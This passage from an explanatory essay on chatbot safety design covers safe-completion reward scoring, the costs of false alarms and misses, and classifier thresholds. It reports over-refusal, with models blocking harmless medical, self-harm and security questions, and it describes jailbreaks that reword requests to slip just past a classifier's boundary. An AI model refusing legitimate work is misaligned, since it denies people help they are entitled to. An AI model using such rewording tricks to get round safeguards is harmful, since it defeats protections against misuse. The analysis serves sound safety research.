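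The new method, safe completion, judges the response instead. One reward model scores its safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as direct answers. The reward is h × s.

Suppose a user asks a question that could serve a good or bad purpose, and the reward models score four possible responses like this:

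| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with safer alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Training pushes the chatbot toward the overview. If the user's question were harmless, the full instructions would score 1.0 for safety, and training would favor them instead. Under a yes-or-no rule, the developer would have to choose between the full instructions and a refusal, so a false alarm would deny the user nearly all of the help. When an overview is available, the user loses only some detail, so the developer can be more cautious.

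Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. They compared two small models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts without making it worse on clearly malicious ones, and the remaining mistakes were less severe. Helpfulness also rose substantially. The comparison between the two small models is better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

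The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from how the researchers averaged the scores. They included only safe responses, to keep helpfulness separate from safety. When a model trained to refuse gives a full answer to a dual-use question, that answer is often unsafe and drops out of the average, so refusals make up a larger share of the responses that remain.

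Multiplying the two scores also adds little caution about uncertain cases. Suppose the safety model's score for the full instructions varies, and is 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Their average reward is 0.67, which is higher than the overview's 0.60, so training would favour the full instructions until the chance of a zero passed 40%. If a miss is much worse than that implies, the developer has to make the safety scores more pessimistic or change the formula, because this method, unlike a cascade, has no later threshold where caution could be added.

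Other researchers want to improve refusals without changing which requests a chatbot refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the wording of refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When refusing does harm

False alarms can hurt people as well as inconvenience them, and the arithmetic so far leaves out that harm. Fable 5's biology classifier affected questions about laboratory results and symptoms, as well as clinical work by health professionals. These users still got an answer from a weaker model, which limits the damage, but an outright refusal could be worse. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, and someone asking one may be trying to help a friend in danger.

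In cybersecurity, false alarms can cause the harm that the classifier should prevent. If a chatbot won't help a programmer fix a known flaw, the flaw may stay open to attackers. If, for instance, one in 5,000 wrongly blocked requests leaves a flaw that leads to a break-in, and one in ten misses leads to one, then a miss is only 500 times as bad as a false alarm. A 0.05% false-alarm rate, which implies that a miss is 1,700 times as bad, would already be too cautious.

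Blocked users can also turn to other models. In the *BioFirewall* tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek-v4-flash refused none of the 141 requests it processed. If nine out of ten blocked attackers get equally good help from another model, blocking prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the probability threshold for blocking should be about ten times as high. Legitimate users who leave may end up with a system that protects them less.

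Under its cybersecurity rules, Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest. The harm of a miss therefore depends on what other developers have released, and it should fall as their models catch up. A safety margin that was reasonable when a model was new could be too wide a year later.

### Misses that could be catastrophic

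The argument for a very wide margin is strongest when a single miss could kill many people. Anthropic gave this as its reason for blocking nearly all biology questions at first. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, so the availability of other models mattered much less.

Suppose a false alarm does $1 of damage, and a miss has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. A miss then does $1 million of damage on average, so the system should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the average request is ten times over that limit. The system should therefore block everything except requests that the classifier can show to be much safer than average, which is roughly what Fable 5 did in biology. A very low threshold is enough to produce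 this result, even if the harm estimate is unbiased.

But the conclusion depends heavily on the chance that a miss leads to the attack, which nobody can measure. If that chance is one in a billion, a miss does $1,000 of damage on average, and the threshold rises to about 0.1%. The system would then allow the great majority of biology questions.

Attackers are another reason for a margin. Anthropic says that many jailbreaks are minor and move a request just past the edge of the classifier's boundary. If the margin is wide enough, requests just past that edge are still harmless. Attackers can also test a visible safeguard repeatedly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. It had hidden some of Fable 5's safeguards for this reason, then apologised and made them visible.

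A margin of this kind can greatly increase the number of harmless requests that are blocked. In the example with ten million requests, if attackers learn to reword harmful requests so that their scores fall by one standard deviation, the classifier with a 0.05% false-alarm rate catches 74% of them instead of 95%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the 95%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1.1%, and the system blocks 110,000 harmless requests instead of 5,000. If the attackers find another rewording that works equally well, lowering the threshold again to match would block almost a million.
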